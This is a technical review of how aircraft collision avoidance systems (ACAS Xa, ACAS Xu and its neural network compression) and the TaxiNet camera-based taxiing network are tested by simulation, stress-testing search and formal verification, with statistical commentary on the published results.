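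In one of Stroeve's simulated encounters, two aircraft with ACAS Xa were turning as they descended. They passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots gave standard responses, and 450 feet apart when one pilot ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded slowly instead, the aircraft had a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The pilot was just starting to follow the first advisory when the system reversed it, and the other aircraft had already begun to climb. A test that includes only standard responses and no response would miss this NMAC.

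Sensor errors can also change the advisories. The usual shortcut, which EUROCONTROL's validation used, misses this effect because it simulates an encounter once without altitude errors and then adds a random error to the final vertical distance. In one of Stroeve's encounters, the vertical distance without errors was 1,376 feet. The combined altitude error has a standard deviation of 76 feet, so an NMAC would require an error of almost 17 standard deviations under this method. Yet when errors were included during the simulation, one run ended in an NMAC because Xa issued a stronger descent instead of changing to a climb.

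The shortcut underestimated the NMAC probability by more for Xa than for TCAS. With horizontal turns, the full simulation's estimate was 63% higher than the shortcut's for Xa and 5.6% higher for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that engineers may have tuned Xa too closely to tests that used the shortcut. The percentages alone are weak evidence for this, because Xa started from a lower risk in these encounters. For example, raising a probability of 0.1% by 63% adds about as much risk as raising a probability of 1% by 5.6%.

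van Beek (2021), in *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, a master's thesis at Delft, varied the settings one by one. Both systems were most sensitive to the probability of a response to the first advisory, the pilot's delay and constant errors in measured altitude. Xa generally had the lower NMAC probability, but it was also more sensitive. Doubling one of the three settings roughly doubled its NMAC probability. Each random case used 10,000 runs, to obtain about 100 NMACs. That requires an NMAC probability of about 1%. At 0.1%, there would be only about ten, with a relative standard error of 32%.

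ACAS Xu also guides remote pilots away from other traffic before a collision threatens. When Stroeve simulated two unmanned aircraft approaching each other at 45 degrees and at the same speed, following this guidance could push an aircraft further and further from its route. The aircraft stayed more than a kilometre apart, so there were no near mid-air collisions, just as there were no crashes among Racetrack cars that parked or drove in circles.

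### Searching for the most likely collision

Random encounters with a working system rarely end in an NMAC, so they give designers few failures to study. Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to search for the most likely path to an NMAC from a given starting situation. Their program controls the seed, the number from which the simulator generates its random events. By choosing a new seed for every second, it can choose how the pilots manoeuvre before and between advisories. Since the probability of a path is a product over its steps, the program adds up logarithms:

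log P(path) = Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ)

A path that needs one manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores −6.9, while a path that needs three, each with a probability of 1 in 20, scores −9.0, so the program ranks the first higher. It also penalises runs that end without an NMAC. The penalty grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so the program can identify which failed attempts came close.

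There are far too many sequences of seeds to try them all, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from computer Go:

1. At each second, the program either tries a new seed or returns to the earlier seed a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)). Here Q is the estimated score, N(s) counts the visits to the situation s, and N(s, a) counts how often the program chose a there. The second term favours seeds with few trials.
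2. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds.
3. It uses the score of the run to update Q for every seed on the path.
4. After 2,000 repetitions, it fixes the best seed for the current second and moves on to the next.

Stress testing returns to an earlier situation by replaying the same random seeds from the start, whereas RARE, the Racetrack training method, has to restore saved states. Lee and colleagues could therefore test the official ACAS X prototype without seeing its internal variables.

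The search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18% of encounters with two aircraft. This figure is the search's success rate, not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. With the same computing time, the search found far more NMACs than random sampling did.

In one encounter, the system advised an aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. The aircraft started its climb from below the other, and the system reversed its advice too late to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Other NMACs involved fast turns or pilots who first moved against the advisory, and nearly all had several causes. Some of the sudden manoeuvres are less likely in reality, because the simulated pilots did not react to the traffic alerts that come before an advisory.

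With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 25% of encounters. In some of them, all three aircraft received the same climb rate and so gained no vertical distance from each other. This happened because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so an aircraft can receive contradictory messages from the other two. Lee and colleagues discussed the problem with the ACAS X developers, who already knew of it, and both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it. The search found this design problem without any knowledge of the design, but their discussion gives no example of a change prompted by the search.

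### Approval and the limits of the encounter models

ICAO's standards now accept ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1, according to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. EASA notes that Xa is the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS for European airspace. EASA worked with the American and European air traffic authorities on an opinion that set out rules to permit aeroplanes with either system. Its text for operators lists both as acceptable.

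Simulated encounters were only part of the evidence. EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1 MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2019) changed the technical standard to correct problems that manufacturers had found in their first implementations. EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its service life because tests of the tracking software covered only tens of thousands of flight hours. Careful testing had missed two recent faults in TCAS equipment, which took more than a year to find and correct.

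The thirty billion flight hours are also based on only 12 million hours of radar data. A type of encounter that happens once in 100 million flight hours would occur about 300 times in thirty billion, but has only an 11% chance of appearing in the radar data at all. If it is missing, the model may still generate it by combining features of other encounters, but nobody could check its frequency against the recordings. For encounters with three or more aircraft, EUROCONTROL had too few recordings to build a reliable model and relied on tests from the development of Xa.

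The risk ratio depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs in the model. Suppose a system has a ratio of 0.001 in straight flight and 0.05 when an aircraft changes its vertical speed. If encounters with a vertical speed change make up 10% of those that would otherwise end in an NMAC, the overall ratio is 0.0059. At 20%, it is 0.0108. Traffic does change in practice, and EUROCONTROL replaced its older models partly because airliners had started to fly higher and at more varied speeds.

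A comparison between two systems can be less sensitive to how often each kind of encounter occurs. TCAS did better than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, but EUROCONTROL estimates this disadvantage at about a tenth of ACAS Xa's overall benefit. These encounters would have to become roughly eleven times as frequent, with all others unchanged, to cancel that benefit.

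Stroeve also warns that the table may come to fit the particular models used in the tests, because designers repeatedly adjust the costs after simulating the encounters. He recommends that authorities use different models for approval. EUROCONTROL's European data provide some of this independence, although its model has the same basic structure as the American one. The evidence is weakest for Xu, because there were too few radar recordings of unmanned aircraft and its developers used encounter models of manned aircraft instead.

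## The neural network proposed in place of the ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu picks its turns from a table of scores that is too large for the computers on many aircraft. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to imitate this table and compared the two in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The network had fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table. In 2022, two other researchers searched for encounters in which networks of the same kind lead to collisions, and found some within a minute. Both results can be true because the simulations measured an average over likely encounters, while the search only had to find one encounter that ends in a collision, however unlikely.

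### From 600 million numbers to 600,000

The table covers encounters with one other aircraft, the intruder. Seven variables describe each state:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the own aircraft's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the own aircraft's
- the own aircraft's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation
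- the previous advisory

For every state, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Its 120 million states therefore need 600 million scores, which take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. The optimisation originally produced a table 180 times as large, and engineers reduced it by removing states in areas where the scores vary smoothly.

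In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain that modern hardware could easily hold the 2-gigabyte table, but that certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. To run on older computers, the table would have to shrink to less than 120 megabytes. Methods that keep the structure of a table did not reach that size without serious errors. One of them, which the 2016 paper calls origami compression, merges similar parts of the table and uses left-right symmetry. Its smallest version still took 173 megabytes and changed the best advisory in 11.6% of states. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes got more than 6% of states wrong.

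The network in the 2016 paper has six hidden layers and calculates the five scores from the seven inputs. Its weights and biases, about 600,000 in total, take up 2.4 megabytes. Its best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states, or about 2.5 million.

### Why squared error loses the order of the advisories

Engineers usually train a network to reproduce numbers by minimising the squared difference between its output and the correct value. This works badly here because the aircraft follows only the advisory with the best score, and the two best scores are often nearly equal. Suppose the scores are costs, so that the lowest is best, and two networks imitate the table as follows:

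| | Weak left | Strong left | Sum of squared errors | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10.0 | 10.4 | | Weak left |
| Network A | 10.3 | 10.2 | 0.13 | Strong left |
| Network B | 9.6 | 10.8 | 0.32 | Weak left |

Network A has the lower squared error, although it gives the wrong advisory. The researchers could have trained a network to output only the best advisory, but ACAS Xu also needs the scores, because it averages them when the exact state is uncertain.

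Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss. It multiplies the squared error by a large factor when the network overestimates the cost of the best advisory or underestimates the cost of another, because only these errors can give another advisory the lowest estimated cost. The factor is four times as large for the best advisory as for the others, because every state has one best advisory and four others. With factors of 20 and 5, for example, the loss for network A is 20 × 0.3² + 5 × 0.2² = 2.0. The loss for network B stays at 0.32 because its errors only widen the gap between the two advisories, so B now has the lower loss.

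With plain squared error, the network gave the same advisory as the table in 72% to 74% of the states that call for a turn. With the asymmetric loss, the share rose to between 90% and 94%. The overall disagreement was only 2.07% because "clear of conflict" is the best advisory in most states. However, the network's best two advisories or their order differed from the table's in 23.8% of states. This later became a problem because ACAS Xu adds further costs in flight that can move the second-best advisory into first place.

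### The test on 1.5 million encounters

The test used an encounter model of the kind described in the previous section. It included sensor noise and gave each encounter a weight for how likely it is in real traffic. These are the weighted results, with one of the origami tables for comparison:

| Version | NMAC probability | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
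| Original table | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami table, 447 megabytes | 1.296 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.3% | 0.68% |
| Neural network | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.1% | 0.69% |

The network's NMAC probability is 18% lower than the table's. The origami table achieved nearly the same reduction by alerting more often, whereas the network alerted less.

The paper gives no confidence interval. If all encounters had the same weight, the probabilities would correspond to about 232 NMACs with the table and 191 with the network. If the two counts came from separate sets of encounters, the standard error of their difference would be √(232 + 191) = 20.6. The difference of 41 would then be about two standard errors. Two equally safe systems would differ by at least that much in about 5% of such tests.

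Unequal weights could make the evidence weaker or stronger than this. If a tenth of the NMACs had nine times the weight of the others, those few encounters would strongly influence both totals, and the difference would be only 1.2 standard errors. If the model instead generated dangerous encounters ten times as often as they occur and gave each a tenth of the weight, the simulations would contain about 2,320 and 1,910 actual NMACs, and the difference would be more than six standard errors.

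The comparison also seems to have tested both versions on the same encounters, as EUROCONTROL did for ACAS Xa and TCAS, which makes the estimated difference more precise. For example, if 170 encounters ended in an NMAC with both versions, 62 only with the table and 21 only with the network, the difference of 41 would be 4.5 standard errors. The researchers could calculate the correct figure from their records of the encounters in which the outcomes differed and the weights of those encounters.

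Surprisingly, the network did better than the table it was trained to imitate. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the gaps between the table's states. The table uses the scores of the nearest stored state, so its advice changes in steps, while the network's scores change smoothly and sometimes lead to an earlier alert. In one simulated encounter, both advised a left turn, but the network did so slightly sooner. The aircraft following the network passed in front of the intruder, while the one following the table could not turn far enough, reversed too late and had an NMAC. This example makes the explanation plausible, but the researchers could have tested it directly by interpolating more smoothly between the table's states and checking whether the network's advantage disappeared.

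The test encounters represent real airspace but concentrate on near misses. An earlier alert helps in a near miss, but it often means more unnecessary alerts elsewhere. The researchers therefore want to test the network on a broader set of encounters before concluding that it really alerts less.

### How badly fitted regions changed the training

The first network took about 50 times as long as the table to produce its scores. ACAS Xu may have to handle up to 30 intruders, each with several possible states, which requires hundreds of calls within the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues first tried to speed up the network in 2018 by removing its least important connections, but the errors had doubled by the time 60% of the connections were gone.

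They then split the network into 45 small ones, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each has about 11,000 weights and biases, and only one runs for any given state. The small networks took 3% less time than the table.

For this study, the researchers had also updated the table to reduce interrupted alerts, in which the system announces "clear of conflict" before the danger is over and then has to alert again. They tested the updated table and three versions of the small networks on 10 million encounters:

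| Version | NMACs per 10 million | Alerts | Reversals | Interrupted alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| Small networks, first version | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Clear-of-conflict penalty removed from training | 1,564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Also trained with in-flight costs | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first version had 25% more NMACs than the table. To find out why, the researchers plotted the network's errors over the intruder's possible positions and found a band where the fit was poor. In this band, the table adds a penalty to "clear of conflict" so that an alert does not end while the aircraft are still on course for a collision. The penalty applies after a turn advisory if the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on straight paths. With r for the intruder's relative position and v for its relative velocity,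 the time and distance of the closest approach are

t = −(r · v) / |v|², d = |r + tv|

Suppose the intruder is 20,000 feet ahead and 3,990 feet to the side, and approaches at 800 feet per second on a parallel path. Then t is 25 seconds and d is 3,990 feet, so the penalty applies in full, but at 4,010 feet it would not apply at all. A neural network of this kind computes a continuous function and needs many of its weights to approximate such a jump, which makes it less accurate elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had the program use the formula above to add it back to the network's output. The fit improved even close to the own aircraft.

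The remaining excess reversals came from the asymmetric loss. In flight, after a strong turn, ACAS Xu adds penalties to weak turns and to "clear of conflict" so that strong alerts do not end too early. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.5 for a weak turn raises the table's value for weak left to 10.5, and strong left becomes the best advisory. Network B has widened the gap between the two, so its value for weak left rises only to 10.1, still well below its 10.8 for strong left, and it keeps advising the weak turn. The researchers solved this by adding the in-flight penalties to the table's values only when determining which advisory the loss should treat as best. The scores the network had to learn stayed the same.

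Julian and colleagues write that the final version outperforms the table in everything except reversals. For near mid-air collisions (NMACs), the evidence supports only the conclusion that it is about as safe as the table. The two NMAC counts, 1,451 and 1,472, differ by 0.4 standard errors if they are treated as unweighted counts from separate encounters. On the same calculation, the increase in NMACs after the first split was 6.5 standard errors, so the simulations were precise enough to show that the split had caused a real problem and that the new training had mostly removed it.

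### Searching backwards from a collision

A simulation starts with the aircraft far apart and follows them forwards. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from the collisions and worked backwards. They analysed a set of 45 networks under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the own aircraft keeps its speed, the sensors make no errors, and every turn begins immediately. A collision under these conditions is a fault in the advice itself. The search works as follows:

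1. The program divides all collision states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart with no vertical separation, into small cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, it calculates all the states from which the aircraft could have arrived there in one second under a given advisory.
3. It rounds these earlier states to a grid, runs the network on every grid point, and keeps only those where the network gives that advisory.
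4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from the states that remain. If none remain, the rounded system cannot reach the cell. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the program has found a complete path to a collision.
5. It replays the path with the original network, without rounding. If the aircraft do not collide, it makes the grid finer and searches again.

As in statistical model checking, the program only has to call the network, but the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs. The search was feasible with seven inputs, and a computer with 128 virtual processors usually found a collision in less than a minute.

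One of these collisions begins with both aircraft at the same altitude and 61,462 feet apart. The own aircraft flies at 114 feet per second (68 knots). The intruder is behind it and to the left, flies at 1,100 feet per second (652 knots), and is heading 17 degrees further to the right. If both aircraft flew straight, the intruder would cross behind the own aircraft and pass it on the right, about 4,260 feet away. But the network advises a right turn when the aircraft are 54,540 feet apart, and keeps advising right turns until the own aircraft has turned almost 90 degrees, into the intruder's path. After 61 seconds, the two aircraft are 253 feet apart.

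Another path lasts 159 seconds, with the intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. As the intruder passes directly behind the own aircraft, the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but the network switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision. Giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle instead could remove the jump, since both change smoothly as the intruder passes behind.

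Most of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for faster own aircraft. They succeeded for speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (592 to 711 knots), which is faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. When they lowered the speed to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision at 964 feet per second, with a final distance of 498.5 feet, 1.5 feet below the limit.

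The proof applies only to the system that rounds its inputs, so an aircraft would have to round them in the same way in flight. The proof also checks the distance only once per second. Two aircraft that approach each other head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks by enlarging the sets of states.

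### What random runs had missed

Bak and Tran also tested the networks with random simulations under the same assumptions. They drew the starting directions and speeds uniformly from the whole operating range and simulated 1.5 million encounters, then repeated this 100 times. An average of 17.07 encounters per 1.5 million ended in a collision when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, compared with 0.07 when they started at different altitudes and converged.

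Random simulation can therefore show that these networks are unsafe, but it is misleading about which encounters are dangerous. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, every intruder in a collision flew faster than 927 feet per second. The text describes these cases as slow intruders and fast own aircraft, but the reported average speeds, 998 feet per second for the intruder and 133 for the own aircraft, show the opposite. An engineer might conclude from these runs that the networks are safe against slower intruders, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

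The statistics do not justify that conclusion. None of the roughly 112 million runs with an intruder below 900 feet per second ended in a collision. By the formula for zero observed failures, the failure probability for such intruders is at most 2.7 in 100 million, at 95% confidence. The collision at 390 feet per second is consistent with this limit, because the aircraft could always collide from a small set of starting states without the overall probability exceeding it.

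The 2016 result is compatible with the collisions for the same reason. An encounter model based on real traffic would rarely generate an aircraft flying at 68 knots with another approaching from behind at 652 knots at the same altitude. If one encounter in ten million were like this, a test of 1.5 million encounters would have an 86% chance of containing none. Even if one did occur, it would be counted among the roughly 190 NMACs, which the paper reports only as a total. Bak and Tran point out that comparing NMAC counts with and without a system can hide the collisions that the system causes, so analysts need to report those separately.

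It is uncertain how rare this kind of encounter is for unmanned aircraft, because models of manned traffic may contain too few slow aircraft. Most of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow own aircraft, so a realistic share of slow aircraft could raise the NMAC probability.

Bak and Tran analysed different networks from those in the published simulations. The 2016 test used a single network with seven inputs, and the 2018 paper describes 45 networks with 45 neurons per layer. Bak and Tran's 45 networks have 50 neurons per layer. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes the networks commonly used to test verification tools as prototypes trained on an early version of the table. Bak and Tran also take the advisory directly from the network's scores, without the in-flight costs in the 2018 system.

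The table was not run on the same encounters, so it is unclear whether compression caused the collisions. If the table also turns the aircraft into the intruder's path, the fault comes from the original scores, and a more accurate network would reproduce it. The collisions are strong evidence against using these prototypes, but they do not show that the 2018 networks are less safe than the table.

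### Proofs and benchmarks for the closed loop

Most verification research on these networks still concerns single calls. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes ten properties of the 45 networks, in 186 combinations, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. One of the original properties requires a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Properties like this cannot rule out the tail chase above, because the collision results from many weak right turns in a row, and a single such turn when the intruder is 54,540 feet away is not obviously wrong.

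Julian and Kochenderfer studied the loop with two simplified open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, which resemble early versions of ACAS Xa and Xu. They divided the possible states into cells, determined every advisory the networks could give in each cell, and followed all the resulting movements forward. For HorizontalCAS, with fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, they proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof took 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran proved safety at the same speeds for their larger networks in about a minute on 128 processors, or at most 2.2 processor hours, but only for the version with rounded inputs.

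The HorizontalCAS proof failed when turn rates could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts in the table and trained new networks, which alerted more often but remained safe when turn rates varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second. They also found that when pilots responded three seconds late, the VerticalCAS networks could keep reversing their advice while the pilot was still following an older advisory. Forbidding a second reversal restored the proof.

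*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) was an early analysis of the full loop with the ACAS Xu networks themselves. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, later defined ten encounters at the same altitude as a benchmark, including a head-on approach and two tail chases. In each encounter, the own aircraft starts somewhere in an area of 10,000 by 400 feet, and both aircraft have fixed speeds. Two tools proved all ten safe. Bak and Tran's collisions involve other speeds and starting positions, so the two results do not conflict.

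The faster tool, nnenum, took 172 seconds per encounter on average, and the slower one, NNV, took 39 hours. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues calculate that 172 seconds is enough time to run 0.13 simulations per square foot of the starting area, or about 520,000 in total. If all of these were safe, they would show with 95% confidence that at most about six in a million starts are unsafe. For an encounter this narrow, the proof takes no longer than the simulations and rules out unsafe starts entirely. Covering the whole operating range this way would take an enormous number of such encounters.

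In one tail chase from the benchmark, the two tools simulated flights from the same starting positions that ended up as much as 1,100 feet apart, because the tools gave different advisories at one step. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect this happened because the tools calculate the aircraft's motion slightly differently. A proof for one implementation may therefore not describe exactly what another does in flight.

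*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposes further properties for the closed loop and provides simulation code with two aircraft models, a simple one and one of an F-16 fighter. It uses random runs to estimate how close each property is to the boundary between safe and unsafe, since properties near the boundary are the most useful tests for both proofs and searches.

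*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates formal lower and upper bounds on the probability that a random input violates a property. On one ACAS Xu property, its bounds were mostly tighter than those of ProbStar, an earlier tool, and took about as long to compute. The bounds need no confidence level because they do not come from samples. Because they so far apply only to a single call of the network, they do not bound the probability of a collision.

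*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents safety nets as a way to certify neural networks by design. For the 2016 network, a simple safety net could be a list of the table's advisories for the 2.5 million states where the network disagrees with the table. At five bytes per entry, the list would take about 12 megabytes, well within the 120 megabytes that older aircraft computers allow. With the list, the system would give the table's advisory in every state the table stores. Its advisory could still differ when ACAS Xu averages the scores of several states, and it would repeat any bad advice in the table.

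## An aircraft steered along a taxiway by camera

Seven variables describe an encounter in ACAS Xu, few enough for Bak and Tran to search backwards through a grid of their values. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers, and almost no combination of them forms a picture of an airport. An engineer checking a network that steers by camera therefore needs a model of the image the camera would produce from each position, and the result is only as reliable as that model. Several groups have studied this problem with TaxiNet, a prototype network from Boeing that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway or runway.

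### From an image to a steering angle

The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller turns these estimates into a steering angle φ. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use the rule

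φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The numbers make sense if p is in metres and the angles are in degrees. The aircraft taxis at v = 5 metres per second, has L = 5 metres between its front and back wheels, and moves in each time step Δt as follows:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ, θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

An aircraft that is 4 metres to one side of the centreline and parallel to it steers back at about 3 degrees. As its nose swings towards the line, the second term reduces the steering, which limits the overshoot.

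The controller receives only the network's estimates, so errors in them affect the steering. If the network always overestimates the heading by one degree, the aircraft settles where 0.74p + 0.44 = 0, which is 0.59 metres from the centreline. A constant heading error of 2.5 degrees puts it 1.5 metres away. Errors that change sign from one image to the next do much less harm, because the aircraft turns slowly and the errors largely cancel. How long errors last therefore matters as well as how large they are.

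### Four thousand simulated runs

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, diagnosed its failures and retrained it. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions and checks each run against a specification, and X-Plane, a flight simulator that renders the camera images and simulates the aircraft's motion. Boeing did not at first tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they could not know what gaps the training data had. They later trained their own copy of TaxiNet and repeated the experiments, and the published figures come from these repeated experiments.

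Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since many test runs began further away, Fremont and colleagues relaxed this to

◇[0,10] □(|p| ≤ 1.5)

The aircraft has ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres and must then stay there until the run ends after 30 seconds. For each run, VerifAI drew the following conditions:

- a time between 6 am and 6 pm, all equally likely
- with probability 2/3, no rain and one of six types of cloud, and otherwise rain with a type of cloud that suits it
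- a starting point up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 2,000 metres down the runway, with a heading error of up to 30 degrees

The researchers chose these ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time, but it met the specification in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. The researchers give no confidence intervals, but for 4,000 independent runs the 95% intervals are about ±1.5 and ±0.9 percentage points. The choice of conditions matters more than this sampling error, because at a real airport storms are rarer than clear skies and few aircraft begin to taxi 8 metres off the centreline at an angle of 30 degrees.

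### Finding the causes

VerifAI stored the conditions and the robustness value of every run. Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness values against each condition and found several weaknesses. TaxiNet nearly always succeeded in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also failed when the aircraft started between 1,350 and 1,500 metres down the runway. Robustness values for those runs were about −30, which means that the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, where the centreline and edge markings disappear.

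Only 7.5% of the starting points lie in this stretch. An aircraft that taxis the whole length of the runway crosses the intersection every time, so its chance of leaving the runway could be much higher than 9.1%.

TaxiNet's poor performance between 2 and 3 pm without clouds was harder to explain, because the images were bright and it did very well at noon, the brightest time. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that it is much fainter under clouds. They ran a cloudless scenario at evenly spaced times, with and without shadows in X-Plane. Without shadows, the strong afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

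They then repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run met the specification, so the steering rule was adequate and errors in the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

### Retraining and testing again

Fremont and colleagues trained three new networks, each with as many images as the original:

| Network | Training images | Runs that meet the specification | Runs that leave the runway |
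|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's selection | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Drawn at random from the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Spread evenly over the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | More from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on the test conditions removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the intersection remained a problem. For the specialised network, the researchers took half of the training images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, up from a fifth. With this network, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed by several metres. Over the rest of the runway, the network did worse than the other two new ones.

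If each figure comes from about 4,000 runs, the difference between 82% and 83% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 83% and 86% is 3.7 standard errors. The larger difference is good evidence that the specialised network is better under these conditions. It is weaker evidence that the method of choosing its images is better, because each method produced only one network, and training again with the same method might change the result by several points.

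The researchers trained the generic network further with 20% more images, but images of known failures did not improve its success rate. The rate rose from 82% to 85% when the extra images came from the general conditions, stayed at 82% when they came from a distribution that VerifAI had learned from failures, and fell to 73% when they showed only the intersection. Gros and colleagues had more success on Racetrack with extra training in weak areas, but they kept some training in all areas and repeated their checks ten times.

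Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They suggest repeating the cycle, enlarging the training set and trying a more complex network.

### An image generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. A verifier needs a precise description of the possible inputs, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels look like a runway. The researchers therefore trained a generative adversarial network, the same kind of model as the small racing car's learned lidar, on 10,000 images from X-Plane. Its inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading and two numbers between −1 and 1 that account for other differences between images, such as where the centreline dashes fall. Its output is the 8-by-16 greyscale image that the controller receives. Connecting it to the controller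 gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

Before attempting the proof, Katz and colleagues simulated the aircraft from nine starting offsets, once with images from X-Plane and once with generated ones. The paths were similar, and all of them stayed on the runway and converged near its centre. They say this supports the safety claim but gives no guarantee, because simulations do not cover every possible path. Even with randomly drawn starts, nine successes would show only that the failure probability is at most 28%, at 95% confidence.

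The proof used the same cell-by-cell method as Julian and Kochenderfer, with the range of offsets and headings divided into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for some cells near the edge in which the aircraft points outwards.

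The proof allows for the worst image at every step, so it covers both lasting and changing errors. But it applies only to images that the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues searched for the generated image closest to each training image. They found that an earlier generator could produce images of the runway only between two dashes. They also limited the two extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced faulty images near the ends of the range. This excludes 36% of the combinations from the proof, although they report that the generator still matched the training images about as well.

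All the training images came from a 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers leave other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore does not cover the changes in light that caused many of the earlier test failures.

### Errors summarised as probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid drawing images at all. They replace both the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table of how often TaxiNet gives each answer in each true situation. They built it from 11,108 images with known positions, after sorting headings into three classes:

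| True heading | Images | TaxiNet answers "straight" | "Left" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the aircraft's offset, in five bands from far left to far right. Together with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft, the two tables form a Markov chain. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The calculation requires no simulated runs and took less than 0.1 seconds for 29 moves.

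The published model is small enough to follow one path by hand:

1. The aircraft begins on the centreline, heading straight. It turns right by mistake with probability 26.6%, mostly because TaxiNet gives its heading as "left". It is now right of the centreline and heading right.
2. It should turn left, but with probability 19.9% the estimates lead it straight on, into the far-right band.
3. With probability 17.2% it again continues straight on, and leaves the taxiway.

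The product is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091. The matching path on the left adds less than 0.01 percentage points, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading much more reliably. The probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves is therefore about 0.9%.

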